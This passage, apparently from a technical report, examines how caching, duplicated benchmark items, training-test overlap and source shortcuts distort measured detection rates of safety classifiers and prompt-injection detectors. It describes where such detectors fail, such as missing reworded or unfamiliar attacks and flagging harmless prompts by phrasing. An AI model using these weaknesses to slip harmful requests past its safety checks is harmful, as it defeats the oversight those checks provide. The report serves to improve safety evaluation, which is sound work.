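The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. If an earlier request's similarity reaches the threshold, the gateway returns the stored response and adds a header that marks it as a hit. WSO2 suggests 0.85 as a starting threshold. Entries in the sample configuration last an hour.

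If a tester sends the knife question and then "What's the best way to put an edge on a chef's knife?", the similarity might exceed 0.85. The gateway would then return the response to the knife question both times. In a test of whether rewording gets past the classifier, the rewordings would never reach it. They would all receive the same stored verdict, so ten wordings would provide no more information than one.

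Two prompts can also share most of their words but need different verdicts, such as "How do I protect my house from burglars?" and "How do burglars get into a protected house?" WSO2 warns that a cache with a similarity threshold below 0.75 may return responses to unrelated questions.

Safety classifiers might be especially prone to such mistakes if their instructions include a long policy. By default, the WSO2 gateway embeds the entire request, so two test items that follow the same thousand-word policy could have almost identical embeddings, even if one is harmful and the other isn't. The operator can avoid this by configuring the gateway to embed only the field that contains the item.

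WSO2 built its cache for language models in general, so it affects a safety test only if requests to the classifier, or to the whole guarded application, pass through the gateway.

### Why provider prompt caching does not replay verdicts

Companies that serve language models offer prompt caching, which stores intermediate calculations, not answers. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses its calculations for that shared beginning, processes the rest and generates a new answer. This helps when a guard model has a long policy, because the policy stays the same while the test items change. OpenAI lists a change of model as a cause of a cache miss, so a new model does not reuse the old model's calculations.

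Unlike with a response cache, the model still generates output when a run uses the provider's cache. In an example from UK AISI, the usage figures show that a run used 13,684 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It read 11,442 of them from the provider's cache and wrote 1,711 to it, and the model generated 509 tokens of output. With Anthropic's models, reading tokens from the cache costs about 90% less than ordinary input, and writing them to it costs about 25% more.

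An incident at LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to different models, supports the distinction. When a compatibility change disrupted prompt caching, LiteLLM found that every answer was still correct and that the problem showed only in the count of tokens read from the cache. Prompt caching therefore affects cost and speed, so a tester who only wants the detection rate can leave it on.

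### A new classifier with old verdicts

Suppose a response cache stays in use after the classifier that filled it is replaced by a new version, and the cache key contains the classifier's alias but not its version. The test set has 200 harmful and 100 acceptable items. The old version catches 140 of the harmful items (70%) and flags 10 of the acceptable ones (10%). The new version catches 168 (84%) and flags 20 (20%).

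If the tester reruns the test while all the entries are still valid, the software reports 70% and 10% again. The reported detection rate is 14 points too low, and the doubling of false alarms does not appear. If the new version were worse than the old one, the same fault would make it look better than it is.

If the tester first adds 100 new harmful items, the software replays the 200 old verdicts and runs the classifier only on the new items. If the new version also catches 84% of those, the reported rate is (140 + 84) / 300 = 74.7%, which is not the rate of either version.

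Refreshing only some cached entries can make the measured detection rate higher than either version's true rate. Suppose the developer reruns only the 60 items that the old version missed, and the new version catches 42 of them. Adding these to the 140 stored detections gives 182 out of 200, or 91%. But the new version misses 14 of the items that the old one caught, and these still count as detections because their stored verdicts were not refreshed. The new version's true total is 126 + 42 = 168 out of 200, or 84%.

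Replays also make the classifier look faster than it is. If a stored verdict takes 2 milliseconds and a fresh one takes 300, the run with 200 stored and 100 fresh verdicts averages 101 milliseconds, with a median of 2. Promptfoo requires testers to disable the cache when they measure response time. A deployed verdict cache makes the service faster, but the test measures that benefit correctly only if users repeat prompts as often as the test does.

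Researchers can make the same mistake without caching software by copying scores from an earlier publication. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, using Perspective API, a commercial classifier that scores text for toxicity. The RealToxicityPrompts dataset, published in 2020, included Perspective API's scores for about 100,000 text fragments. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in 2023, the number of toxic ones fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic.

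Old scores also distorted comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, used Perspective API to score texts generated by 37 models, and kept the old scores as it added new models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts when the benchmark was about six months old, so any changes came from the classifier. The share of texts rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking, including one that rose from 35th to 23rd.

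Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark organisers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a new model. If the control scores have changed, the organisers should rescore all the earlier models. The same check would reveal an unannounced update to a safety classifier, provided the control set bypasses the cache.

### Documented faults and their reach

Caches can also fail while the classifier stays the same. *fix* (2024), by the Promptfoo developer typpo, added the test's variables to the cache key for models that testers connect through Python. Until then, two tests with the same prompt but different variables could presumably share a cache entry. LiteLLM merged a similar repair, and the title of CodSpeed's *fix(caching): add Responses API params to cache key allow-list* suggests that LiteLLM's key had also omitted some request settings.

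Portkey, which runs a gateway for language models, reports in *Cache Collision (Now Resolved)* (2025) that a bug introduced during other caching repairs caused "erroneous cache collisions", in which a request matches another request's cache entry. The collisions did not cross accounts, and Portkey reversed the change in July 2025. While the bug was live, an evaluation that ran through the gateway with caching on could have received verdicts on the wrong items.

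It is not possible to tell from these reports how many published results contain replayed verdicts. Software documentation lists the default settings, but only an evaluation's logs can be used to check whether the tester changed them and how many calls were cache hits. The HELM comparison is the clearest evidence that old verdicts reached published results, but the errors affected toxicity scores for language models, not the detection rate of a safety classifier.

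### Forcing a fresh verdict

The methods of cache-busting solve different parts of the problem.

| Method | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No-cache flag | The testing tool calls the classifier for every item | Caches in a gateway or guardrail stay on |
| Version in the key | An update to the classifier leads to new calls | Reruns of one version can still return stored verdicts |
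| Cleared store | The next run starts without old verdicts | Later runs can replay the new ones |
| Nonce outside the text | The key changes but the input does not | Caches elsewhere may ignore the extra field |
| Nonce inside the text | Most exact-match caches miss, even inside the tested system | The classifier reads a different input |

A no-cache flag is the simplest choice for a final measurement, but tools differ in what they do with the new results. LatticeFlow AI has one policy that ignores old results and discards the new ones, and another that ignores old results but stores the new ones for later runs. Under the first policy, a later run that allows reuse can return the old results again if its specification still matches them.

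For routine development, including a version in the cache key costs less, because the tester pays for new calls only after an update. The version should cover everything that affects the verdict, including the policy text, and also the threshold if the cache stores labels instead of scores. Inspect lets the tester add named values to the key, such as a version or a run number.

DSPy, a library for building programs on language models, caches answers by default. Users who want a fresh answer supply a new nonce in a dedicated field, "rollout_id", and set the temperature above zero. The library then calls the model again and stores the new answer, without adding anything to the prompt.

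A nonce inside the text is less reliable. Adding spaces does not work with NeMo Guardrails, which collapses them before matching. A short code may not change the meaning of a request enough to avoid a match in a semantic cache. A nonce also has no effect on the lmms-eval cache that uses only document numbers. At the start of the prompt, a nonce can prevent the provider's prompt caching and raise the cost, with no benefit to the test.

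More seriously, the classifier scores the nonce along with the rest of the prompt. A string such as "x7Qp-4419" might resemble the random characters that attackers add to prompts, which would raise the harm score. It might also dilute the harmful words and lower the score. Either effect could change the verdict on an item close to the threshold.

A control experiment can measure this effect:

1. Switch off every cache between the tester and the classifier, and check the logs, headers or response times for hits.
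2. Send each item twice without a nonce, to find out how often the verdict changes by itself.
3. Send each item with several different nonces, in the same position and of the same length.
4. Compare the verdicts item by item, separately for harmful and acceptable items.

Suppose a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same input, and it catches 168 of 200 harmful items without a nonce. Adding a nonce makes it miss 12 of those and catch 4 others, which lowers the detection rate from 84% to 80%. It is less certain that the nonce would lower the rate on other items. If it were equally likely to change a verdict in either direction, the 16 changed verdicts would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time.

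Caches must be off for both versions of each item, with and without the nonce. Otherwise a cache may return old verdicts for the items without a nonce, and the comparison would mix the effect of the nonce with the effect of any update made since those verdicts were stored. A tester who cannot switch off a cache in someone else's service can instead use items that nobody has sent before and add a nonce to a random half. This needs a larger sample, because the two halves contain different items.

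### How much fresh calls can vary

Measuring how often a model changes its answer also requires fresh calls. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first posted in December 2025) measured this for refusals by chat models. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different labels across the 20 runs.

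For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the current version of Larsen's paper reports that single runs matched the majority label from all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. Single runs matched the majority label from runs at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

These figures probably overstate how well one run predicts new runs, because the single run is one of the runs that determine the majority. If a model had an even chance of refusing or complying, one of five runs would match the majority about 69% of the time but would match a new run only 50% of the time.

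Larsen tested chat models, not safety classifiers, but the model that labelled their responses did much the same job as an output guard. At temperature 0, Llama gave five identical responses to each of 643 prompts, and the labeller, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels to the responses for 1 of them. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and the labels were mixed for 9. The labeller ran at temperature 1, which probably contributed. A response cache keyed on the text would have returned one label for all five copies and hidden these disagreements.

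Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical outputs. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text in all five runs for only 17.6% of prompts, probably because of small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations. lmms-eval would still treat a request at temperature 0 as deterministic and cache the response. A tester who wants to know whether a classifier is stable at temperature 0 therefore has to switch the cache off.

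## What audits of safety datasets find

Turning off every cache makes the classifier judge each item afresh, but the items may still repeat one another or the training data. Auditors look for these repeats by comparing texts, and their counts depend heavily on what they accept as a match.

### How auditors find duplicates

To find exact matches, the auditor runs every text through a hash function and looks for texts with the same code. Changing the case of one letter changes the code, so auditors usually standardise the texts first. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, ignored capitals and extra spaces when comparing prompts. Exact matching almost never links two different requests, but it misses a repeated prompt if one word has changed.

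Comparing ID numbers instead of texts is an even weaker way to find duplicates. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that check formal versions of written problems, found that none of the problem numbers in its 950-row test set appeared in the training data. When the team compared the texts, 298 of the rows (31.4%) had the same problem statement as a training row.

**Shared word sequences.** An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Auditors often compare two texts by their Jaccard similarity:

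similarity = (n-grams in both texts) / (n-grams in at least one of them)

"How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" and "How do I clean a kitchen knife?" share two of their eight distinct 3-grams, so their similarity is 0.25. "What's the best way to put an edge on a chef's knife?" shares no 3-gram with the sharpening question, so their similarity is 0. A different request therefore scores as more similar than a rewording of the same one.

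Comparing every pair takes too long in a large collection. The 464,092 training rows of Oblakov and colleagues form about 108 billion pairs. They screened for near-duplicates with MinHash, which estimates Jaccard similarity from short summaries:

1. The program hashes all the n-grams in a text and keeps the smallest value.
2. It repeats this with many different hash functions, for example 128, so each text gets a list of 128 values.
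3. For each function, the chance that two texts have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity. If 96 of the 128 values agree, the similarity is about 0.75.
4. An index of the lists finds likely matches without comparing every pair.

The choice of n strongly affects what an overlap check finds. *MiST* (2026), a report on language models for cybersecurity, uses a common rule that flags a training text if it shares even one 13-gram with a benchmark. The sharpening question has only seven words, so this rule would miss an exact copy of it unless the software handles short texts separately. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) measured the overlap between a guard's training data and two agent benchmarks at several values of n. Short n-grams overlapped because they are mostly common phrases, but the overlap was zero at n = 10 and n = 13. This result is good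 evidence that the training data contains no long passages copied from the benchmarks, but it is not good evidence that the data contains no reworded ones.

An auditor can compare the texts' embeddings by cosine similarity, as a semantic cache does. This can match the two wordings of the sharpening question. However, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two general language models, warns that a similar style can bias the result. Two unrelated requests for a "step-by-step guide" might look alike, for example. The Nemotron developers used similarity scores only to pick candidates, and a language model then checked each one. They removed about 0.09% of the training samples they checked, but those samples matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions. Reporting only the first figure would make the overlap look negligible.

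Word matching also misses translations. Oblakov and colleagues found 0.07% overlap with the training data for their English prompt-injection test, but 27.1% for the Russian version of the same items. To check their search, they planted test items in the training data. The search found all the exact copies, and copies shortened by a fifth still scored at least 0.70 out of 1.

### No agreed threshold

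An auditor who uses Jaccard similarity or embeddings must decide how similar two texts have to be to count as duplicates. *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for specialised fields, sets the embedding threshold at 0.9. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, reports results at both 0.70 and 0.85. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) looks for paraphrases between 0.75 and 0.95, and leaves pairs above 0.95 to exact matching. These numbers are not directly comparable if the embedding models differ, because two models can give the same pair of texts different similarity scores.

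A lower similarity threshold finds more rewordings but also links more requests that only look alike. This problem is worse in safety data than in most other data, because developers deliberately pair harmful prompts with acceptable ones on the same topic. Oblakov and colleagues first tried a rule based on runs of four characters, which removed 92% to 96% of candidate training rows. They then switched to runs of three words, but strict near-matching still removed too many of the acceptable Russian prompts in these pairs.

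### AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests that researchers often use to test whether chat models refuse. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of items within each collection. They counted an item as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other item reached a set threshold, and as unique otherwise. They then did the same with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut down to the size of each safety dataset.

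Of AdvBench's 520 items, over 11% were duplicated at a similarity threshold of 0.99 and over 45% at 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% of its items duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in its mathematics set.

The share of AdvBench that counts as duplicated ranges from about a tenth to about nine tenths, depending on the threshold. Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that no threshold is generally accepted, which is why they added the mathematics problems as a baseline. They consider it lenient, since nobody expects school mathematics to be as varied as real attacks. But the problems usually run to several sentences with different stories and numbers, while AdvBench consists of short instructions that often use the same phrases. Some of the gap at 0.85 may therefore come from shared phrasing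 rather than shared intent, though the results at 0.95 and 0.99 are harder to explain that way.

Both authors work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company, which stands to gain if people think existing datasets are poor. But *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crime, also reports heavy repetition in AdvBench. It counts 24 AdvBench questions about bombs, most of them highly similar and often only a word or two apart. Its developers also have an interest in finding fault with AdvBench, because they are offering an alternative to it.

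The number of distinct requests in AdvBench depends on how its duplicates are grouped, which the duplicate shares do not show. At 0.85, about 57 items have no match and 463 have at least one. If the 463 form pairs, AdvBench has about 288 distinct requests, but if they form one large group, it has 58. At 0.95, the same calculation gives about 287 to 403. An error bar calculated as if all 520 items were independent is probably too narrow, and calculating the design effect would require the size of each group.

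### KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD

Network security had this problem long before guard models existed. Researchers widely used the KDD Cup 99 dataset to test intrusion detectors, programs that label network connections as normal or as attacks. In 2009, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, removed every exact repeat and found that most of the data disappeared:

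| | Records | Distinct records | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 4,898,431 | 1,074,992 | 78% |
| Test set | 311,027 | 77,289 | 75% |
| Attacks in the test set | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88% |
| Normal connections in the test set | 60,591 | 47,911 | 21% |

Attacks made up 81% of the original test set but only 38% of its distinct records. Two attacks that flood a network with traffic, smurf and neptune, accounted for over 71% of the test set. A program that recognised only these two would therefore have detected at least 88% of the attacks.

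Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven types of detector on three samples each. All 21 detectors were right on 86.64% of the original test records and on 83.41% of the distinct ones, so the test was easy even without repeats. To make it harder, the team built a new dataset, NSL-KDD, with no repeats and a smaller share of easy records. All 21 detectors were right on only 47% of its test records.

One type of detector, the support vector machine (SVM), did better on NSL-KDD than on the original test. It had scored 65.01% on the original because it misclassified one of the most frequent records, and that record appears only once in NSL-KDD.

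Sapre, Ahmadi and Islam (2019), in *A Robust Comparison of the KDDCup99 and NSL-KDD IoT Network Intrusion Detection*, trained and tested four detectors on each dataset. Their detection rates were:

| Detector | KDD Cup 99 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 91.1% | 62.1% |
| SVM | 93.4% | 81.4% |
| Random forest | 90.8% | 61.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 85.4% | 17.5% |
| Average | 90.2% | 55.6% |

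Average accuracy at naming the type of attack also fell, from 91.5% to 71.3%. Sapre and colleagues attribute that drop to the repeated records in KDD Cup 99, but their comparison cannot separate the effect of repeats from that of the harder selection of records. The training data also changed. To save computing power, they trained the SVM on 0.05% of each training set, or about 247 records from KDD Cup 99 and 63 from NSL-KDD. They trained the random forest on about 494 and 126. Some of the drop for these two detectors could come from the smaller NSL-KDD training samples.

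### Prompts that safety datasets share

Guard developers use a small number of public datasets, some of which share sources. BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers with safety labels, took its questions from two older collections, including HH-RLHF. According to *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), SafeRLHF reused BeaverTails prompts with answers from three language models. A guard trained on BeaverTails and tested on SafeRLHF may therefore judge new answers to questions from its training data.

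*ExpGuard* reports that 18.6% of the prompts in its dataset closely match a BeaverTails prompt, and attributes this to the HH-RLHF prompts that both datasets use. The figure for WildGuardMix, another large dataset for safety classifiers, was 5.1%.

A classifier that remembers a prompt from training can sometimes label a new answer to it correctly without reading the answer. When Kadadekar pooled the training and test parts of a 30,000-row version of BeaverTails, only 11,597 of 30,120 answers belonged to prompts with both safe and unsafe answers. The other 61% belonged to prompts whose answers all had the same label, so remembering the prompt would be enough to label them. Simple classifiers that saw only the prompt could do well on full datasets, but they fell to near chance when every prompt had both kinds of answer. Kadadekar tested general text embeddings rather than guard models, so the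 size of this effect in guard models could differ.

Keeping all the answers to a question on the same side of the split prevents this leak. Kadadekar rebuilt the splits that way, and *Not Safe for All* (2026) did the same for prompts to image generators, keeping each prompt together with its five dialect versions. The paper then compares 5-grams across the split and reports a highest similarity of 0.68, for a single pair. It concludes that the test set contains no paraphrases of training prompts. The comparison does not support that conclusion, because two prompts can make the same request without sharing any 5-gram.

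*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a paper on protecting chat models from harmful retraining, reports overlap between the BeaverTails subsets that earlier studies used for safety training, for attacks and for evaluation. The team built three separate sets for its own experiments.

Exact repeats of a whole prompt and answer are less common. Kadadekar removed them, along with identical pairs that had contradictory labels. The removed rows made up 0.3% of BeaverTails, 2.9% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 10.6% of the usable rows in Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset from NVIDIA.

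Oblakov and colleagues report overlap between their training data and several public tests. The overlap was 21.3% for Aegis 2.0 prompts, where 176 of the 1,964 items had exact copies in the training data, not counting greetings and similar prompts without real content. It was 3.2% for ToxicChat, which contains user prompts from a public chatbot demonstration. They also trained on WildGuardMix and do not treat its test split as an independent check. A rival guard from NVIDIA was trained partly on Aegis 2.0 and had the highest score on Aegis prompts, 0.87. Several other guards scored 0.86, so a small gain from the overlap could have decided first place.

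Duplicates can also occur only among benign items. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, found that 10.5% of items across its datasets were exact duplicates of items in another dataset. All of them were benign, mostly stock instructions and email headers. Such duplicates can make the false positive rate look lower than it is, but they don't affect the detection rate.

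### What developers remove

A claim that training data was cleaned means little unless developers also report the rule they used and the tests they checked, as Oblakov and colleagues do. They compared candidate training rows with only four internal test sets, which included Aegis 2.0 but not the other public benchmarks. The stage that supplied most of the data removed only exact copies of whole messages with at least 40 characters, and flagged near matches for later review. This explains how Aegis 2.0 could still overlap so much with the training data even though it was checked.

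Outsiders can seldom check whether a detector's training data contains benchmark prompts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tried to audit a group of prompt-injection detectors, but the developers of only two had published enough about their training data to make this possible. The other developers had at most named their sources. For one of the two, the researchers searched the training data for the first 80 characters of each attack in a benchmark. For the other, they first had to download public datasets named in the developer's script. Both searches find only verbatim copies, so they give a minimum for the overlap between the training data and the benchmark.

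### From overlap to inflated scores

Recomputing a score without the overlapping items shows how much it depended on them. The effect is often small:

| Test set | Items removed | Score on all items | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 prompts, exact copies | 10% | 0.8229 (F1) | 0.8230 (F1) |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts, at least half the text shared | 20% | 0.8229 (F1) | 0.809 (F1) |
| S-Eval attacks | 10% | 0.806 (detection rate) | 0.784 (detection rate) |
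| Formal versions of problems | 31% | 0.961 (detection rate) | 0.955 (detection rate) |

The first three rows come from Oblakov and colleagues and the last from *Beyond Solver Verdicts*. For Aegis 2.0, the measured overlap again depends on the matching rule. In S-Eval, a set of attack prompts, all the overlap was in one category of jailbreaks, which the team removed entirely. The guard had caught 99.6% of the prompts in that category, possibly because their wording was in its training data or because those attacks are easy to recognise.

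*Our Own Jev* (2026), a study of models that judge recorded sessions, shows that removing test items that overlap the training data can lower a model's score even if the model never trained on them. Of its 200 test sessions, 56 overlapped the training data. On one of the test's questions, a model without any of that training scored 83.9% on those 56 sessions and 68.1% on the other 144, so removing the overlap would lower its score by about 4.4 points. The trained models lost 1.5 to 3.8 points, so their losses need not come from memorisation.

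These recomputations address overlap with training data. For repeats within a test set, the tester needs the detection rate per intent, which counts each distinct request once. Golchin and Wetter argue that the duplicates in AdvBench can make models look safer than they are, but duplicates can also make models look less safe. Suppose AdvBench contains 150 distinct requests and a guard misses 24 of the 520 items, for a detection rate of 95.4%. If the misses are 24 requests with one wording each, the rate per intent is 126/150, or 84%. If they are all wordings of a single request, it is 149/150, or 99.3%.

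## Experiments that keep whole datasets out of training

Even without duplicates, a test set can resemble the training data too closely if both come from the same source. Suppose a team collects 1,000 harmful requests that all begin "Give detailed instructions for" and 1,000 acceptable texts that are all office emails, then trains a classifier on a random 80% and tests it on the rest. None of the 400 test items appeared in training, but the classifier can label them all correctly by checking for the opening phrase. It would flag "Give detailed instructions for sharpening a kitchen knife" and pass a harmful request that someone put in an email.

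Source-level hold-out guards against this by leaving a whole dataset out of training and testing on it. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing repeats the process with each dataset in turn.

### A comparison on 18 datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin compared LODO with ordinary testing on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Of these, 47% are harmful, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor that may benefit if existing guardrails look unreliable, but the datasets are public and he released his code.

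His classifiers are linear probes, which read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. The main one takes the activations h at the end of the user's message and applies logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training sets only the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged.

For the ordinary test, Fomin used five-fold cross-validation. He shuffled all the prompts, divided them into five parts, and tested on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset contributed to both training and testing. For the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test, he merged two datasets that share a system prompt, then tested on each of the resulting 17 datasets after training on the other 16.

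He compared the results by AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the threshold used to classify prompts as harmful.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
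| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. (Subtracting the AUCs in the last row gives 16.9 points, not 16.5.) The LODO figures may be slightly too high, because Fomin used LODO accuracy to choose which layer of each model to read.

At a false positive rate of 3%, the Llama probe under LODO caught 64% of plain harmful requests, 56% of jailbreaks and 60% of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, those figures fell to 46%, 20% and 21%.

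Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison by source. The first column of results comes from a probe that trained on other items from the same dataset:

| Dataset | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, LODO | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
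| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples, and deepset's test set has only 116 items, so the drop in accuracy on deepset could be due to chance. Every prompt in mosscap is harmful, so accuracy on mosscap is the detection rate. The prompts in enron are all acceptable emails, so the drop in accuracy on enron is a rise in the false positive rate, from 0.8% to 17.4%.

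The drop also depends on the language model. InjecAgent is a set of injection attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Under LODO, the probe caught 98.9% of these attacks when applied to Llama-3.1-8B but none when applied to Qwen-3.5-2B.

### Recognising the source

Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset that each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. With the plain activations used for the main results, accuracy was 89.1%.

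A prompt's source often determines its label, because six of the 17 datasets contain only harmful prompts and five contain only acceptable ones. The mosscap prompts, for example, all follow the same system prompt, which gives the model a secret password. A probe trained on mosscap could learn to output "harmful" whenever this system prompt appears, whatever the user asks.

Going by the published dataset sizes, a program that scored each prompt only by its source's share of harmful items would have an AUC of about 0.97 and label about 90% of the prompts correctly. That AUC is higher than the real probe's 0.912 under LODO. A cross-validated AUC of 0.996 on this collection is therefore weak evidence that a classifier recognises attacks.

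Fomin tried seven ways to make the probes depend less on the source:

| Remedy | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the source | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best reveal the source | −1.75 |
| Give items from large datasets less weight, in proportion to size | −1.0 |
| Do the same in proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
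| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and acceptable items within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Switch off 22 source-dependent features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None came close to eliminating the gap, though the search for good settings was not exhaustive, and the original probes already balanced the two classes overall.

Removing the 16 source-revealing directions did more harm than removing 16 random ones, which changed accuracy by 0.02 points on average. This suggests that some of the information that identifies the source also helps identify attacks. The effect varied widely by dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks written as emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

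### What the gap combines

Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. To look for them, he compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when one dataset was missing:

retention = the smallest value of (weight without a dataset) / (weight with all datasets)

He counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama were shortcuts, but switching them all off lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The share of features counted as shortcuts ranges from 14% to 56% for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7.

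The largest drop in the table, on jayavibhav, can't be explained by the probe recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Half the prompts in jayavibhav are harmful, so a program that knew only the source would label about half of them correctly, while the probe reached 94.5% with jayavibhav in training. The probe must have learned something about the difference between harmful and acceptable prompts in jayavibhav that it couldn't learn as well from the other datasets. This could be a type of attack, a labelling rule or a habit of phrasing. Near-duplicates between jayavibhav's training and test prompts could also contribute. The paper's duplicate audit would have missed them because it compared different datasets with each other.

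Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation does not eliminate the leak from acceptable prompts that appear in more than one dataset, although Fomin argues that it does. When he holds out one of those datasets, the copies in the other datasets stay in the training data. If the published figure of 10.5% for such copies is a share of all items, about a fifth of the acceptable prompts have a copy in another dataset. The false positive rate under LODO is therefore probably too low, and removing the copies would widen the gap, as Fomin expects.

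Holding out a dataset can also remove the only training examples of a certain kind of text that have a certain label. Without enron, the emails left in training come largely from LLMail and BIPIA, where all or nearly all prompts are attacks. The probe may then learn to associate emails with attacks, which would help explain the extra false alarms on enron. A developer who trained on a more balanced collection might see a smaller drop.

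The pooled AUC is harder to interpret because a different probe scores each held-out dataset. If one probe gives higher scores in general, its acceptable prompts can outrank another probe's harmful ones, even if both probes rank their own datasets well. The best threshold did vary between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. But these scoring differences don't fully explain the pooled AUC, since the AUC within single datasets fell as low as 0.655.

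Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing can also overstate how well a classifier generalizes if a similar dataset stays in training. When Fomin held out whole categories instead, accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the classifier could no longer train on AdvBench when tested on HarmBench, or the reverse. Accuracy on indirect injections hardly changed.

A low score on an unfamiliar dataset may mean that the classifier was built for another task. ProtectAI's guard, a dedicated prompt-injection detector, caught every password-extraction attempt and 73.6% of jailbreaks in Fomin's collection, but none of the plain harmful requests. A dataset may also be unfamiliar to one classifier but not to another. According to *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta tests its PromptGuard classifier on datasets chosen to differ from PromptGuard's training data, and for that reason does not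 publish competitors' scores on them.

### Changing the wording of test items

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found much larger drops than Fomin did when they trained probes on just two datasets, one harmful and one acceptable. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-back items from the same two datasets. On unfamiliar harmful datasets, they caught 0% to 30.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of AdvBench, depending on the language model and the training data. Fomin's Llama probe, trained on 16 datasets, caught 42.8% of HarmBench and 90.8% of AdvBench under LODO. The probes differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that more varied training data helps.

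When all the harmful prompts come from one dataset and all the acceptable prompts from another, a probe can separate them by source alone. Wang and colleagues tested whether their probes detected harm or phrasing. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each test prompt but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the acceptable data still flagged 64% to 79% of these harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17%.

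The prompts were harmless both before and after rewriting, so the fall must come from the change in phrasing. This is stronger evidence about cause than the drop on unfamiliar datasets, though it concerns false alarms rather than missed attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) similarly tests defences by adding words associated with attacks to harmless inputs, and also finds false alarms.

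The share of acceptable prompts that a detector flags also depends on where those prompts come from. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of MTK, a jailbreak detector, to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. The same thresholds flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of acceptable prompts from real users in ToxicChat, depending on the language model.

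### Planting test items in training data

LODO and cross-validation train classifiers with and without a dataset, so the gap between them does measure an effect of training on that dataset. But the dataset brings its style, topics, types of attack, labelling rules and near-duplicates all at once. A planting experiment changes much less:

1. The researcher divides a benchmark into two halves at random.
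2. One model trains on data that includes the first half, or rewordings of it, in place of an equal number of other examples.
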